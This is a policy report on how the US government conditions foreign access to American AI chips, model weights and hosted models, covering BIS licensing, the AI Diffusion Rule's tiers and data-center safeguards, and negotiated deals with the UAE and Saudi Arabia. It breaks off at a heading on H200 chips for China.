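# Security conditions on foreign use of American AI, scaled to the host country

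## How American AI reaches users abroad and how the government controls it

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country, who may receive them and on what terms. The main US statute for items with both civilian and military uses is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since October 2022, BIS has used these regulations to control exports of the chips that train and run advanced AI. BIS justified these controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) on the grounds that models trained on such chips can improve weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants them for that purpose.

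The government can attach conditions to access instead of simply allowing or refusing it. A condition is a requirement that a foreign buyer, operator, user or government must meet to get or keep access. Some conditions bind a company, such as a duty to check who its customers are. Others bind the host country, which is the country where the chips are located or where the foreign user works.

### Four routes to American AI

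A foreign company can buy chips outright. BIS has the most leverage before export, when it can refuse the sale or attach conditions to its approval. The EAR still apply after delivery, covering resale to another country and transfer to a new owner in the same country. They also cover some chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Morgan Lewis's *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) also cites General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to use, store, finance or service a controlled item while knowing of a violation connected with it. But if BIS orders a foreign operator to stop using a chip, the chip keeps running unless the operator obeys. BIS can impose penalties or block the next shipment, though blocking shipments gives it less leverage once the buyer has the chips it needs. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements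 for Advanced Computing Items* (May 31, 2026) allowed bona fide data center operators to keep using installed chips "until further notice", so BIS could still order them to stop later.

A customer that rents computing power has remote access, sending its work over a network to chips that someone else owns. The data center operator can set terms in the contract and end the service at any time. The US government has less direct control, particularly when the operator is foreign. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity this way fell outside the EAR and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not import. The rule of November 19, 2026 narrows that gap by requiring a license for chips bound for data centers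 that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy can duplicate it and run the model on their own machines without the developer, so a developer or government can set conditions before a transfer but has no dependable way to withdraw access afterwards. *AI Export Controls*, from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that research institutes linked to China's army had built an intelligence tool on Llama, a model whose weights Meta had made public. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote its first control on weights in January 2025, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The control covered certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. BIS removed the export classification for those weights in November 2026.

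Most users abroad reach American AI over the internet, through an app or a programming interface, while the model's weights stay with the developer or its cloud provider. The developer can verify identities, restrict functions, watch for misuse and close an account within minutes. A government that wants to set conditions on access must work through the developer, and the resulting restrictions can affect more users than the government targeted. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two of its Claude models for all customers by the day after a Commerce Department order against foreign access, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

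### How a license works

A license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. The exporter first classifies the item to determine whether it needs one. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 of the control list, and computers containing them fall under 4A090. The exporter then checks the destination, because many entries require a license only for certain countries. Next it checks the end user and the company that ultimately owns it. Finally it considers the end use, because use in a missile program can require a license even when the item and country alone would not.

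Exporters cannot avoid the last two checks by not asking questions. The EAR define "knowledge" to include awareness that a circumstance is highly probable, so an exporter that ignores warning signs may be liable. Morgan Lewis describes a July 2025 settlement, the first of its kind, in which an exporter paid $140 million on that basis.

BIS often consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy on applications. It starts from a published review policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or a case-by-case judgment. The conditions attached to an approval largely determine how useful it is to the applicant.

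The rules for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China combine controls on the item, destination, end user and end use. On January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved such sales from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips must fall below set limits on computing power and memory bandwidth, and they must ship from the United States to China or Macau. The end user must run know-your-customer checks that screen its own customers and keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The end use may not be military. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the applicant must list remote users with ties to any of eight places, including Russia, Iran and China.

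Other terms in the same rule have little to do with the buyer's security. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume that goes to American customers, and the sale may not delay American orders. Oddly, a Chinese company can seek case-by-case review for a data center in China but faces a presumption of denial if it wants the same chips for one in a third country.

Some exporters can skip the individual application because a license exception gives standing permission for a class of transactions, or because BIS has approved the foreign recipient in advance as a validated end user. BIS opened validated end user status to data centers in October 2024, and Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country would have to assure the US government that the technology would be safe and secure. A company cannot provide this government assurance by itself. BIS can also require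 a single company to get a license for a named export by sending it an is-informed letter. The June 2026 order to Anthropic took that form.

### Country Groups and total processing performance

Country Groups are lists in the EAR that sort destinations by how strictly BIS treats exports to them. Group A:5 is among the most favored. Group D has a column for each kind of concern, including national security (D:1), missile technology (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5, which includes China). A country can be in several columns. The chip rule of October 2023 required a license for destinations in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless they were also in A:5 or A:6, a second list of partners.

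BIS did not design these lists for AI. The United Arab Emirates, for example, came under the 2023 chip requirement because it was listed in the missile column. In July 2026, BIS removed it from that column and added it to A:5 (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). BIS removed Cambodia from D:5 in February 2026 because the State Department had lifted its arms embargo on the country three months earlier (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Because a company can put a subsidiary in a favored country, any firm whose ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau needs a license for advanced chips, wherever the firm operates.

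Total processing performance (TPP) is the regulatory measure of a chip's computing power. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step consists of one multiplication and one addition, hence the factor of two. Manufacturers usually count both already, so in practice one multiplies the advertised operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia rates the server version of its H100 chip at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

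989 × 16 = 15,824, or about 15,800

The chip runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so the product of speed and bit length is the same. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros, but the regulation does not count the sparse figure.

The main control on data center chips starts at a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. The H200 uses the same processor with more and faster memory, so its TPP is about the same, well under the January 2026 ceiling of 21,000. TPP does not measure memory, so BIS set a separate limit on memory bandwidth. For larger orders, applicants add up the TPP of every chip, according to licensing instructions reprinted on CustomsMobile, a trade regulation site. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power applies above a total TPP of 12,000,000, or roughly 760 H100s.

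### Two meanings of alignment

Washington's favorable treatment of a country usually reflects political alignment, meaning how closely the country's security and foreign policy match those of the United States. In the Federal Register, for example, BIS justified the UAE rule by citing joint work against Iran and its proxies, the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its investments in the United States and its system for controlling sensitive trade. BIS did not cite the UAE's ability to supervise AI systems.

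An AI system is aligned if it does what its developers and users intend. No developer can yet guarantee alignment, so someone has to monitor powerful systems and be able to stop them. A host country can do this only if someone there has the necessary skill, records and authority. A country that often opposes Washington may have an agency that can recognize a malfunctioning AI system even when a close ally does not.

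Who can supervise foreign use also depends on how the AI reaches users. When foreigners use a model over the internet, its developer can observe requests and intervene. A data center operator that rents out chips may see little more than how heavily they are used. Once a foreign organization holds the model's weights, supervision falls to that organization and its government.

### From October 2022 to November 2026

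- **October 7, 2022:** BIS restricted exports to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment.
- **October 2023:** BIS extended the chip controls to many more countries and to companies with headquarters in D:5 or Macau, wherever they operate. The changes took effect on November 17.
- **October 2, 2024:** Data centers abroad became eligible for validated end user status.
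- **January 2025:** The AI Diffusion Rule sorted the world into three tiers for access to chips and model weights.
- **May 13, 2025:** BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **January 15, 2026:** BIS opened case-by-case review for H200-class chips bound for China.
- **May 31, 2026:** BIS confirmed that the headquarters test of 2023 remained in force.
- **June 12, 2026:** The Commerce Department required a license for foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. On June 26 it exempted named organizations from the Mythos 5 requirement, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and it later withdrew the controls altogether, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.
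- **July 10, 2026:** BIS gave the UAE government and approved companies there license-free access to advanced chips.
- **November 19, 2026:** BIS brought large-scale rental to companies from D:5 countries and Macau under license and formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It also extended chip license requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing diversion, the movement of controlled technology to unauthorized users or places, as the law firm Morrison Foerster sets out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

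### Four views on conditions

People who accept that the United States may control this technology disagree about how it should. Some favor a published scale that shows every government where it stands and which safeguards would earn it more access. Others want Washington to negotiate country by country, trading chips for commitments tailored to each partner. A third group doubts that any promise will hold once the hardware or model weights are abroad, and would withhold the most capable technology from many countries. A fourth would sell widely with few conditions, so that the world builds on American products rather than Chinese ones.

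Much of the dispute is about facts. Scaling conditions to the host country requires a defensible way to assess how that country is governed, and negotiators need one too if their terms are to reflect more than friendly relations. Any system of conditions has to stop enough theft, diversion and remote misuse to justify the burden it imposes. If it cannot, the case for withholding at least the most dangerous capabilities grows stronger. The case for few conditions depends heavily on whether buyers who dislike American terms can find another supplier. The dispute is also partly legal, because it is unclear how far ECRA, a statute about exports, lets the government regulate a data center after its chips have arrived, or a foreigner who only types questions into a model on an American server.

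## The case for one published scale of countries and safeguards

The Biden administration came closest to building a published scale that sets the strictest terms for the destinations the U.S. government trusts least. In October 2024 it created a program for approving individual data centers abroad, and in January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS abandoned the rule two days before companies had to start complying and has since removed most of it, but the rule is still the most detailed scale of this kind that BIS has written into regulation.

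### Approving data centers one at a time

Under the chip rule of October 2023, each shipment of advanced chips to a country such as Saudi Arabia needed its own license. The data center validated end user program offered operators a single approval in advance instead. Data centers could apply wherever the rule required a license, except in countries under a US arms embargo. King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway* (2024) lists Egypt, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Vietnam among the eligible countries. BIS assumed ten applications in the paperwork estimate it printed in the Federal Register (2024).

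The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State reviewed each applicant together, according to BIS's announcement of the program. They asked for much that companies normally keep private. Unless a law prevented it, the applicant had to list its current and potential customers, and it had to disclose any business with organizations on American sanctions or export blacklists. It described the guards and access rules at each site, its network and suppliers, and its plans for cybersecurity, staff vetting and reporting incidents. It also had to state how much computing power each intended use would require, which reviewers could compare with the size of the order.

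To provide the assurances the agencies looked for, the applicant's government would have to approach the Commerce and State Departments itself, according to the Federal Register notice. The agencies also looked at the host country's own export controls and its support for the international agreements under which supplier countries restrict sensitive goods, and the assurances could cover either. The notice left the wording of a sufficient assurance to the talks.

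An approved operator accepted on-site reviews by American officials and reported twice a year which chips it held, when they had arrived, which customers used them and how. BIS set further conditions based on the risk it saw in each case. For example, it might bar anyone working for a country of concern from using the data center, or limit how much computing power the operator could sell to such a country's companies. This made the program flexible, but an applicant could not predict what terms it would get or how large it would be allowed to grow.

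It is unclear whether the program is still in force as of December 2026. The AI Diffusion Rule rewrote the section of the EAR that contained it, and BIS then declined to enforce the rewritten version. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule restored the chip license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which the 2024 program was created to ease. This does not by itself restore the program's 2024 terms, so an operator would need confirmation from BIS before relying on those terms.

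### Why publish the terms

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a legal reason for publishing the terms. It noted in the preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule that ECRA calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely". The rule set limits for 2025 through 2027, which BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) described as a three-year roadmap that industry could use for planning. BIS declined to give figures for later years because the technology, the industry and the security situation might all change.

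BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) lists weapons, surveillance and cyberattacks as security concerns. Jake Sullivan, then national security advisor, wanted the infrastructure for training the most advanced models to stay in the United States and closely allied countries. Other countries could still have large clusters of chips if they accepted safeguards. The policy therefore had a second aim, keeping frontier training among allies, which would remain even if every data center elsewhere were perfectly secure.

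The day after BIS announced the rule, Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, set out the reasoning behind it in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim 2025), which treats compute, the computing power that AI chips deliver, as the source of American leverage over how AI spreads. He explained further on the ChinaTalk podcast's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that smugglers can move chips and Chinese companies can rent them abroad, but a data center operator that depends on continuing American approval is easier to supervise. The operator has to account for its chips and check what its customers are doing. Heim wanted the government to pay attention to how computing power is used throughout the life of a data center, as well as to the sale of the hardware.

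Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant on the same podcast, said that BIS has a small enforcement staff and did not know where the world's AI chips were. Without that information, he said, searching for diverted chips was "like finding a needle in a haystack". A worldwide licensing system would provide it. Heim thought the system might also reduce the number of licenses. Under the earlier rules, Microsoft needed a license for every shipment to a data center in the UAE, but under the new rule one approval would let it build in most of the world.

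This case depends on the safeguards working, which is a separate question. But publishing them is useful in itself, because companies can start meeting a requirement before it applies and governments can see what their neighbors had to accept.

### Three tiers and four ways to get chips

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the rule one of the Biden administration's most ambitious acts of economic and technological policymaking. It was ambitious because it required authorization for AI chips worldwide, with exemptions for some destinations. Many countries had previously faced no license requirement for these chips.

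BIS (2025) named 18 favored countries besides the United States: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company based and headquartered in this group could buy chips without a license or a cap, but it had to certify once that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group without permission, or rent them out to such companies for training the most advanced closed models.

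At the other end, BIS kept its presumption of denial for Macau and the countries under US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and for companies headquartered in any of them. All other countries fell into the middle tier, which Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) put at about 120 countries. This tier included Poland, Israel, India, Singapore, Brazil and the Gulf states. BIS named the favored countries in the regulation but set no test for adding others.

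A buyer in the middle tier could get chips in four ways.

A company could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license, or about 1,700 H100 chips at 15,824 TPP each. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply it by ordering through subsidiaries. These small orders did not count toward any national total.

For larger orders, the exporter applied for a license. There was a presumption of approval until the country's total for 2025 through 2027 reached 790,000,000 TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. After that, BIS would follow a policy of denial. A government could raise the cap by as much as 100 percent, to about 100,000 H100s, by giving assurances to the United States.

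A company from any country outside the bottom tier could apply to become a national validated end user, which allowed it to run data centers in one country. It then got its own ceiling there, which rose over time and did not count against the country cap. Building in a second country required a second approval, with a separate ceiling.

A company headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 favored countries could become a universal validated end user, with one approval covering every country outside the bottom tier. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power within the favored group and could put no more than 7 percent in any single country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

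The ceilings for national validated end users rose as follows. The H100 figures come from dividing the rule's TPP limits by 15,824.

| Period | Ceiling per company and country (TPP) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Second quarter 2025 | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| Third quarter 2025 | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
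| First quarter 2026 | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| Fourth quarter 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

These are totals for installed chips, so a company with 40,000 in early 2025 could add 20,000 in the next quarter.

The published terms were most predictable for the companies Washington already trusted. BIS committed to require only the published safeguards from universal applicants, and it aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days. It reserved the right to add requirements for national applicants based on the risks of the location, so a firm from Brazil or Kenya still faced something like the case-by-case bargaining of 2024.

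### Model weights

The rule controlled the weights of closed models, those whose weights are private, if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. Heim told ChinaTalk that the computing for such a model would cost at least $100 million, and the hardware probably $1 billion. He described the control as a precaution about future systems, since no public model had reached that threshold at the time.

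BIS exempted models with openly available weights and any closed model less capable than the best open one, so the threshold for control would rise if open models improved. The control also covered some weights trained abroad, provided the training had used advanced chips made with American technology.

End users headquartered outside the favored group faced a presumption of denial if they sought controlled weights. American and allied companies could install those weights in their own data centers in middle-tier countries if the facility met the standards for cybersecurity and staff. A bank in Thailand could then use the model through a nearby server while the American developer kept the weights. The rule did not restrict ordinary access to models over the internet.

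### What a validated data center had to do

BIS collected the safeguards in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the EAR. Both kinds of validated end user had to meet them.

| Class | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Ownership and ties | Have no ties to restricted foreign military or military-intelligence bodies. Report stakes and debts held by companies from D:5 countries or Macau, apart from very small holdings in some listed companies. |
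| Physical security | Follow parts of a Defense Department building standard. Have no windows in the core server areas. Keep guards on patrol around the clock, or install an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response. Plan against seizure of the chips. |
| Cybersecurity | Meet the controls of FedRAMP High, a demanding US government security standard for cloud services, and have an accredited outside assessor attest to this every year. Detect tampering. Keep logs of use. |
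| Model weights | Store controlled weights on machines that no other organization uses. Limit how fast data can leave through any interface that reaches them. |
| Personnel | Check everyone with unescorted access against US sanctions lists. Exclude people who have worked for the government, military or intelligence service of a D:5 country or Macau. Run a program against insider threats. |
| Supply chain | End any dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from D:5 or Macau companies. Document who holds the chips in transit and report theft or loss within 30 days. Dispose of old chips verifiably. |
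| Customers and uses | Keep checking end users. Refuse support for D:5 military and intelligence bodies, and for censorship or unlawful surveillance. National validated end users also give BIS a customer list twice a year. |
| Reporting | Account for the chips at each facility twice a year. Keep records for five years and open them, and the facilities, to BIS auditors. Tell BIS about any requirement not met. |

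Some of the requirements were quite specific, such as the limit on outgoing data. If an interface was fast enough to extract all the model's weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, reviewed connection. A model with one trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 2 trillion bytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the stricter treatment would begin at roughly 127,000 bytes a second for that model. That rate is far higher than a single chat produces but low for a data center connection.

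National applicants also had to explain how they would show that the chips had stayed in the country. The rule suggested measuring how long a signal takes to travel between the data center and secure servers nearby. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must have come from within about 200 kilometers, whatever the operator reports.

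Two of the requirements concerned politics more than security. An applicant needed a record of respecting human rights, or a credible plan for doing so. A company from a middle-tier country could become a national validated end user only if its government had an arrangement with Washington. If either government withdrew from it, BIS could revoke the company's status.

### A Brazilian company orders 1,500, 40,000 and 200,000 chips

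Suppose a Brazilian cloud company with no Chinese owners had wanted H100s for data centers in Brazil while the rule was in force as written.

Its first order is for 1,500 chips, or 1,500 × 15,824 = 23,736,000 TPP, which is below the annual small-order limit of 26,900,000. The company certifies that it understands the restrictions, will not pass the chips to prohibited users and has not already used up its allowance for the year. Because the shipment exceeds 3,200,000 TPP (about 200 chips), the exporter notifies BIS before shipping. It also submits the certificate within 30 days of the export. No part of the security list applies. BIS could reasonably be relaxed about an order of this size, because 1,500 chips would need more than five years to perform 10^26 operations if they ran at 40 percent of their rated speed.

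The company then decides on a total of 40,000 chips, or 632,960,000 TPP. Under an ordinary license, the order would use 80 percent of Brazil's cap, leaving about 10,000 chips for all other licensed buyers in the country until the end of 2027. If those buyers had ordered first, BIS would refuse any part of the order that exceeded the cap, unless the Brazilian government had obtained a higher one. The exporter would have to attach a purchase order, and the license would normally last a year. Alternatively, the company could become a national validated end user. Its 40,000 chips would then fit under even the earliest ceiling, with room for two more chips, and would not count against the country cap. In exchange, the company would have to meet every requirement on the security list, and the Brazilian government would need its arrangement with Washington.

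At 200,000 chips the total is 3,164,800,000 TPP, four times the country cap and twice what the cap could be with government assurances, so the company would need national status. Even then, it could not have reached that size before July 2026, when its ceiling would have risen to 220,000 H100-equivalents. At the same assumed speed, the cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks, but the company would still need separate permission from BIS to train a closed model of that scale in Brazil.

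It could instead rent from an American or allied company with universal status. Under the 7 percent rule, that company would have to own almost 2.9 million H100-equivalents in total to place 200,000 in Brazil.

The conditions in this example grow stricter with the size of the order but hardly depend on the host country being Brazil. An applicant from Vietnam or Switzerland would have faced the same caps and the same published list. Any difference would have come from the government arrangement and whatever BIS chose to add. The rule divided countries into only three groups, one of which included most of the world.

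### Objections to the design

Critics' clearest example was the European Union, where ten of the 27 members were in the favored group. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* objected that the tiers divided the EU's internal market. A Polish cloud company that wanted more than the small-order allowance for a data center in Germany would have needed an authorization that its German competitor did not, because BIS looked at where the parent company had its headquarters. Goodrich's general reply on ChinaTalk was that the rule only added steps to building in the middle tier and did not stop anyone from doing so. A German company with universal status could indeed have built in Warsaw and supplied Polish customers with computing power, but Polish companies would still not have been on equal terms with German ones, as a single market is meant to ensure.

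Rhodium Group also thought the caps and ratios defied market logic and could soon become obsolete. The figures are easy to attack; India and Luxembourg, for example, got the same 50,000 chips. Goodrich answered that the number was generous for most purposes, noting that the supercomputer that models nuclear weapons at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, then the fastest in the United States, has 44,000 processors. Heim inferred that the 75 and 50 percent ratios were comfortably below the actual shares, so that companies could carry on roughly as before.

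Goodrich's comparison works for science and less well for commercial AI. Heim mentioned that Elon Musk had announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s, twice as many as the cap would have let an entire middle-tier country license over three years. A government that hoped for a national competitor to OpenAI would have found the cap too low, which BIS intended, because it wanted to keep frontier training among allies. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* notes that caps can also reduce the surplus of chips that might reach China, since a country with far more chips than its own users need has more to spare. Heim largely agreed with the critics about obsolescence. He said chips improve exponentially, so any fixed threshold will eventually cover products that nobody meant to control, and BIS would have had to keep revising it.

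Goodrich expected the large American cloud providers to manage the burden, since they already had FedRAMP certification and legal departments. He was less sure about small national cloud companies, and asked whether a Nepalese supplier that could not pass the review should be building an AI data center at all. On the same podcast, Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis expected real losses for Nvidia. He argued that its blocked sales would not simply move to the West, because the West was short of data centers for the chips. He thought that companies with universal status would "benefit massively". The host, Jordan Schneider, concluded that a country such as Brunei would end up renting from Amazon instead of owning its own system.

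The defenders did not really dispute that. Goodrich argued that Thailand would gain more from spending $5 billion on using AI than on owning the machines. Heim compared the arrangement to the banking system, in which a country gets service on demand but can also lose it. That possible loss of service is the objection of a government worried about dependence on Washington. Heim acknowledged that the rule had drawbacks and that no design could avoid them all.

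CSIS expected such governments to drift slowly away from American control rather than openly defy it. It also noted a loophole in the rule, which exempted open weights and so gave countries in the middle tier a reason to favor open models, including those from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* argued that the rule might instead draw companies toward the United States, because validated status rewarded them for cutting their ties to Chinese suppliers. In early 2025 there was little Chinese hardware for anyone to switch to. Goodrich said that nobody had found a large AI data center outside China running on Chinese chips, and Heim knew of only two AI systems trained on Huawei's Ascend 910 among the 260 for which he had hardware information. Heim also said the rule was most likely to fail if American terms stayed too strict while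 Chinese supply improved, because China could then fill the gap.

The rule had a gap even by its own standards. BIS barred validated operators from training the most advanced closed models for companies outside the favored group, but they could rent out computing power for running models unless BIS also restricted such rentals by data centers in the United States. A Chinese company without military links could still have done a lot with that computing power.

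Goodrich had wondered whether the Commerce Department could administer anything this large, but that was never tested. BIS set up a public dashboard to track each country's use of its cap and last updated it in February 2025. Three months later, BIS abandoned the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

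## The case for negotiating terms with each country

President Trump was in Abu Dhabi two days after BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, and that month his administration agreed to let the United Arab Emirates buy far more chips than the rule would have allowed. BIS has not replaced the rule with another worldwide scale, and Washington has mostly negotiated terms with one government or company at a time. Supporters of this approach want American chips and models used around the world. They also think a government eager for chips will make security commitments it would otherwise refuse.

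*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) makes the fullest argument for bargaining. Janet Egan, a former Australian official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reasoned that the United States could ask a lot of buyers because no other country could then supply advanced AI chips on a large scale. She expected this advantage to fade as China built up its own industry and as American restrictions gave even friendly governments a reason to look elsewhere. She argued that while the advantage lasted, the United States should offer partners computing power below the frontier and keep the largest clusters at home and with its closest allies.

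In return, partners would accept "proportionate security standards". Egan gave no formula for proportion, but she wanted each agreement to fit the partner's ambitions and the risks that partner posed. She put the UAE and Saudi Arabia first because they might outbuild the United States. They have money and cheap energy, and their rulers can override permitting rules. She wanted agreements with them to protect data centers against theft and diversion, and to keep either country from overtaking the United States in computing power.

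Brazil has close technology ties with China, so Egan would stop Chinese companies from renting frontier-scale computing power there and offer Brazil help using AI in areas such as agriculture to make up for the restriction. India has banned more than 200 Chinese apps, but smugglers have moved AI chips through the country to Russia. For Australia, she imagined a remote data center protected to American standards, modeled on Pine Gap, the joint US-Australian intelligence base. The most trusted partner would thus get the most sensitive work and probably some of the strictest physical security, a combination that a simple scale from trusted to distrusted countries would not reflect.

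### The Emirati deals of 2024 and 2025

The UAE is the main test of this approach, which began there under Biden. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security advisor. The companies backed the deal with a binding assurance agreement, which promised the US and UAE governments that they would protect and use the technology in specified ways. G42 also agreed to give up its Chinese partnerships and equipment. In December 2024, after long negotiations, the US government approved chips for a data center in the UAE that Microsoft would run.

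The break with China was a large concession, and Washington got it by withholding chips. But Egan notes that G42's Chinese investments reportedly went to another fund under Sheikh Tahnoon's control. If so, G42 no longer owned them, but largely the same people still had interests in China.

The May 2025 framework was much larger. It included plans for a five-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi, and it reportedly let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year through 2027, with a possible extension to 2030. G42 would receive 100,000 of them a year, and American companies building in the UAE would get the rest. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a middle-tier country could have licensed at most 100,000 chips in three years, even with government assurances. For each facility G42 built in the UAE, it would have to build an equivalent one in the United States.

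Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the agreement contained "strong security guarantees" against diversion, but neither government had published them when Egan wrote in July 2025. She thought they would need to include cybersecurity and physical security standards, strong know-your-customer checks and ways to detect missing chips. Although she is a leading advocate of bargaining, she wanted to start from something like the published list, and proposed the security requirements in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule as a baseline.

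The Commerce Department issued the first licenses under the framework in October 2025, for American companies' projects. It reportedly did so after the UAE had presented plans for matching investment in the United States. In November it approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation at the time, for G42 itself. The America First Policy Institute is a think tank close to the administration. Its paper *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* quotes the department as demanding "rigorous security and reporting requirements" from Gulf buyers, and says the administration has since dropped many of them.

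### How the July 2026 rule works

On July 10, 2026, BIS replaced much of this licensing with standing permission for named recipients. It kept the AI chip license requirement for the UAE despite moving the country to Country Group A:5, and exempted only shipments whose final recipient and end users all appear on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR. Purchasers and middlemen do not have to be on the list. In other A:5 countries, BIS was not enforcing the requirement at the time, except for companies with Chinese or similar parents.

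According to the Federal Register, the list has three parts:

- **Government agencies:** All UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, can receive chips without a license. State-owned corporations and government contractors do not qualify on that basis.
- **Emirati companies:** G42 and Core42, its cloud computing business, can receive chips without a license for a limited time.
- **American companies:** Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI qualify, along with their subsidiaries.

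The agencies and the American companies can also use License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization, a standing permission that covers certain military items, satellites and industrial equipment. It is useful to a data center builder mainly for items such as thermal cameras. G42 and Core42 got the chips but not this wider permission.

Other companies can ask BIS to add them to the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security advisor. The Defense and Energy Departments, which helped review data centers under the 2024 program, have no formal role in the decision. BIS published no standards for customer checks, guards or network security that a company must meet to join the list or stay on it. G42 may still have such obligations under the 2025 framework or earlier licenses, but nobody outside the two governments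 and the companies can easily tell.

The EAR's restrictions on dangerous end uses and end users still apply to those on the list. Morrison Foerster describes the November 2026 restriction on renting computing power to Chinese companies as an end-use control, so it probably covers G42's data centers too.

G42 and Core42's approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, and if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply like anyone else. BIS did not define the term, which could mean a headquarters in the United States, incorporation there or majority American ownership. Days after the rule came out, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. It is unclear whether selling a minority stake would be enough.

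Making G42 American would give US courts and regulators more power over its management, but it would do little for the physical security of chips in Abu Dhabi, which would still depend on the operator and the Emirati authorities. The deadline does give Washington nine months of leverage, because refusing to renew an approval is easier than recovering chips. Core42 is one of the main beneficiaries of the UAE's new status. Its chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has argued that the change will strengthen AI security and has called some of the commentary on it inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

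### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's deals came out of the same presidential trip, but most were agreements between companies. Humain, an AI company that the Saudi sovereign wealth fund launched just before Trump arrived, made agreements with Nvidia and AMD, each covering chips for 500 megawatts of computing capacity. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the same number of Blackwell chips for Humain as for G42.

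The equal numbers are a little surprising because the two countries had not made equal concessions. Egan writes that Saudi Arabia had not made "any pretense" of cutting its technology ties with China and used Huawei as its main supplier of 5G equipment. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters in March 2026 that Washington required assurances from the Saudi government before selling it advanced chips. The terms, like those for the UAE, are not public. Saudi Arabia did not get the UAE's promotion to A:5, so its companies still need licenses.

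### H200 chips for China

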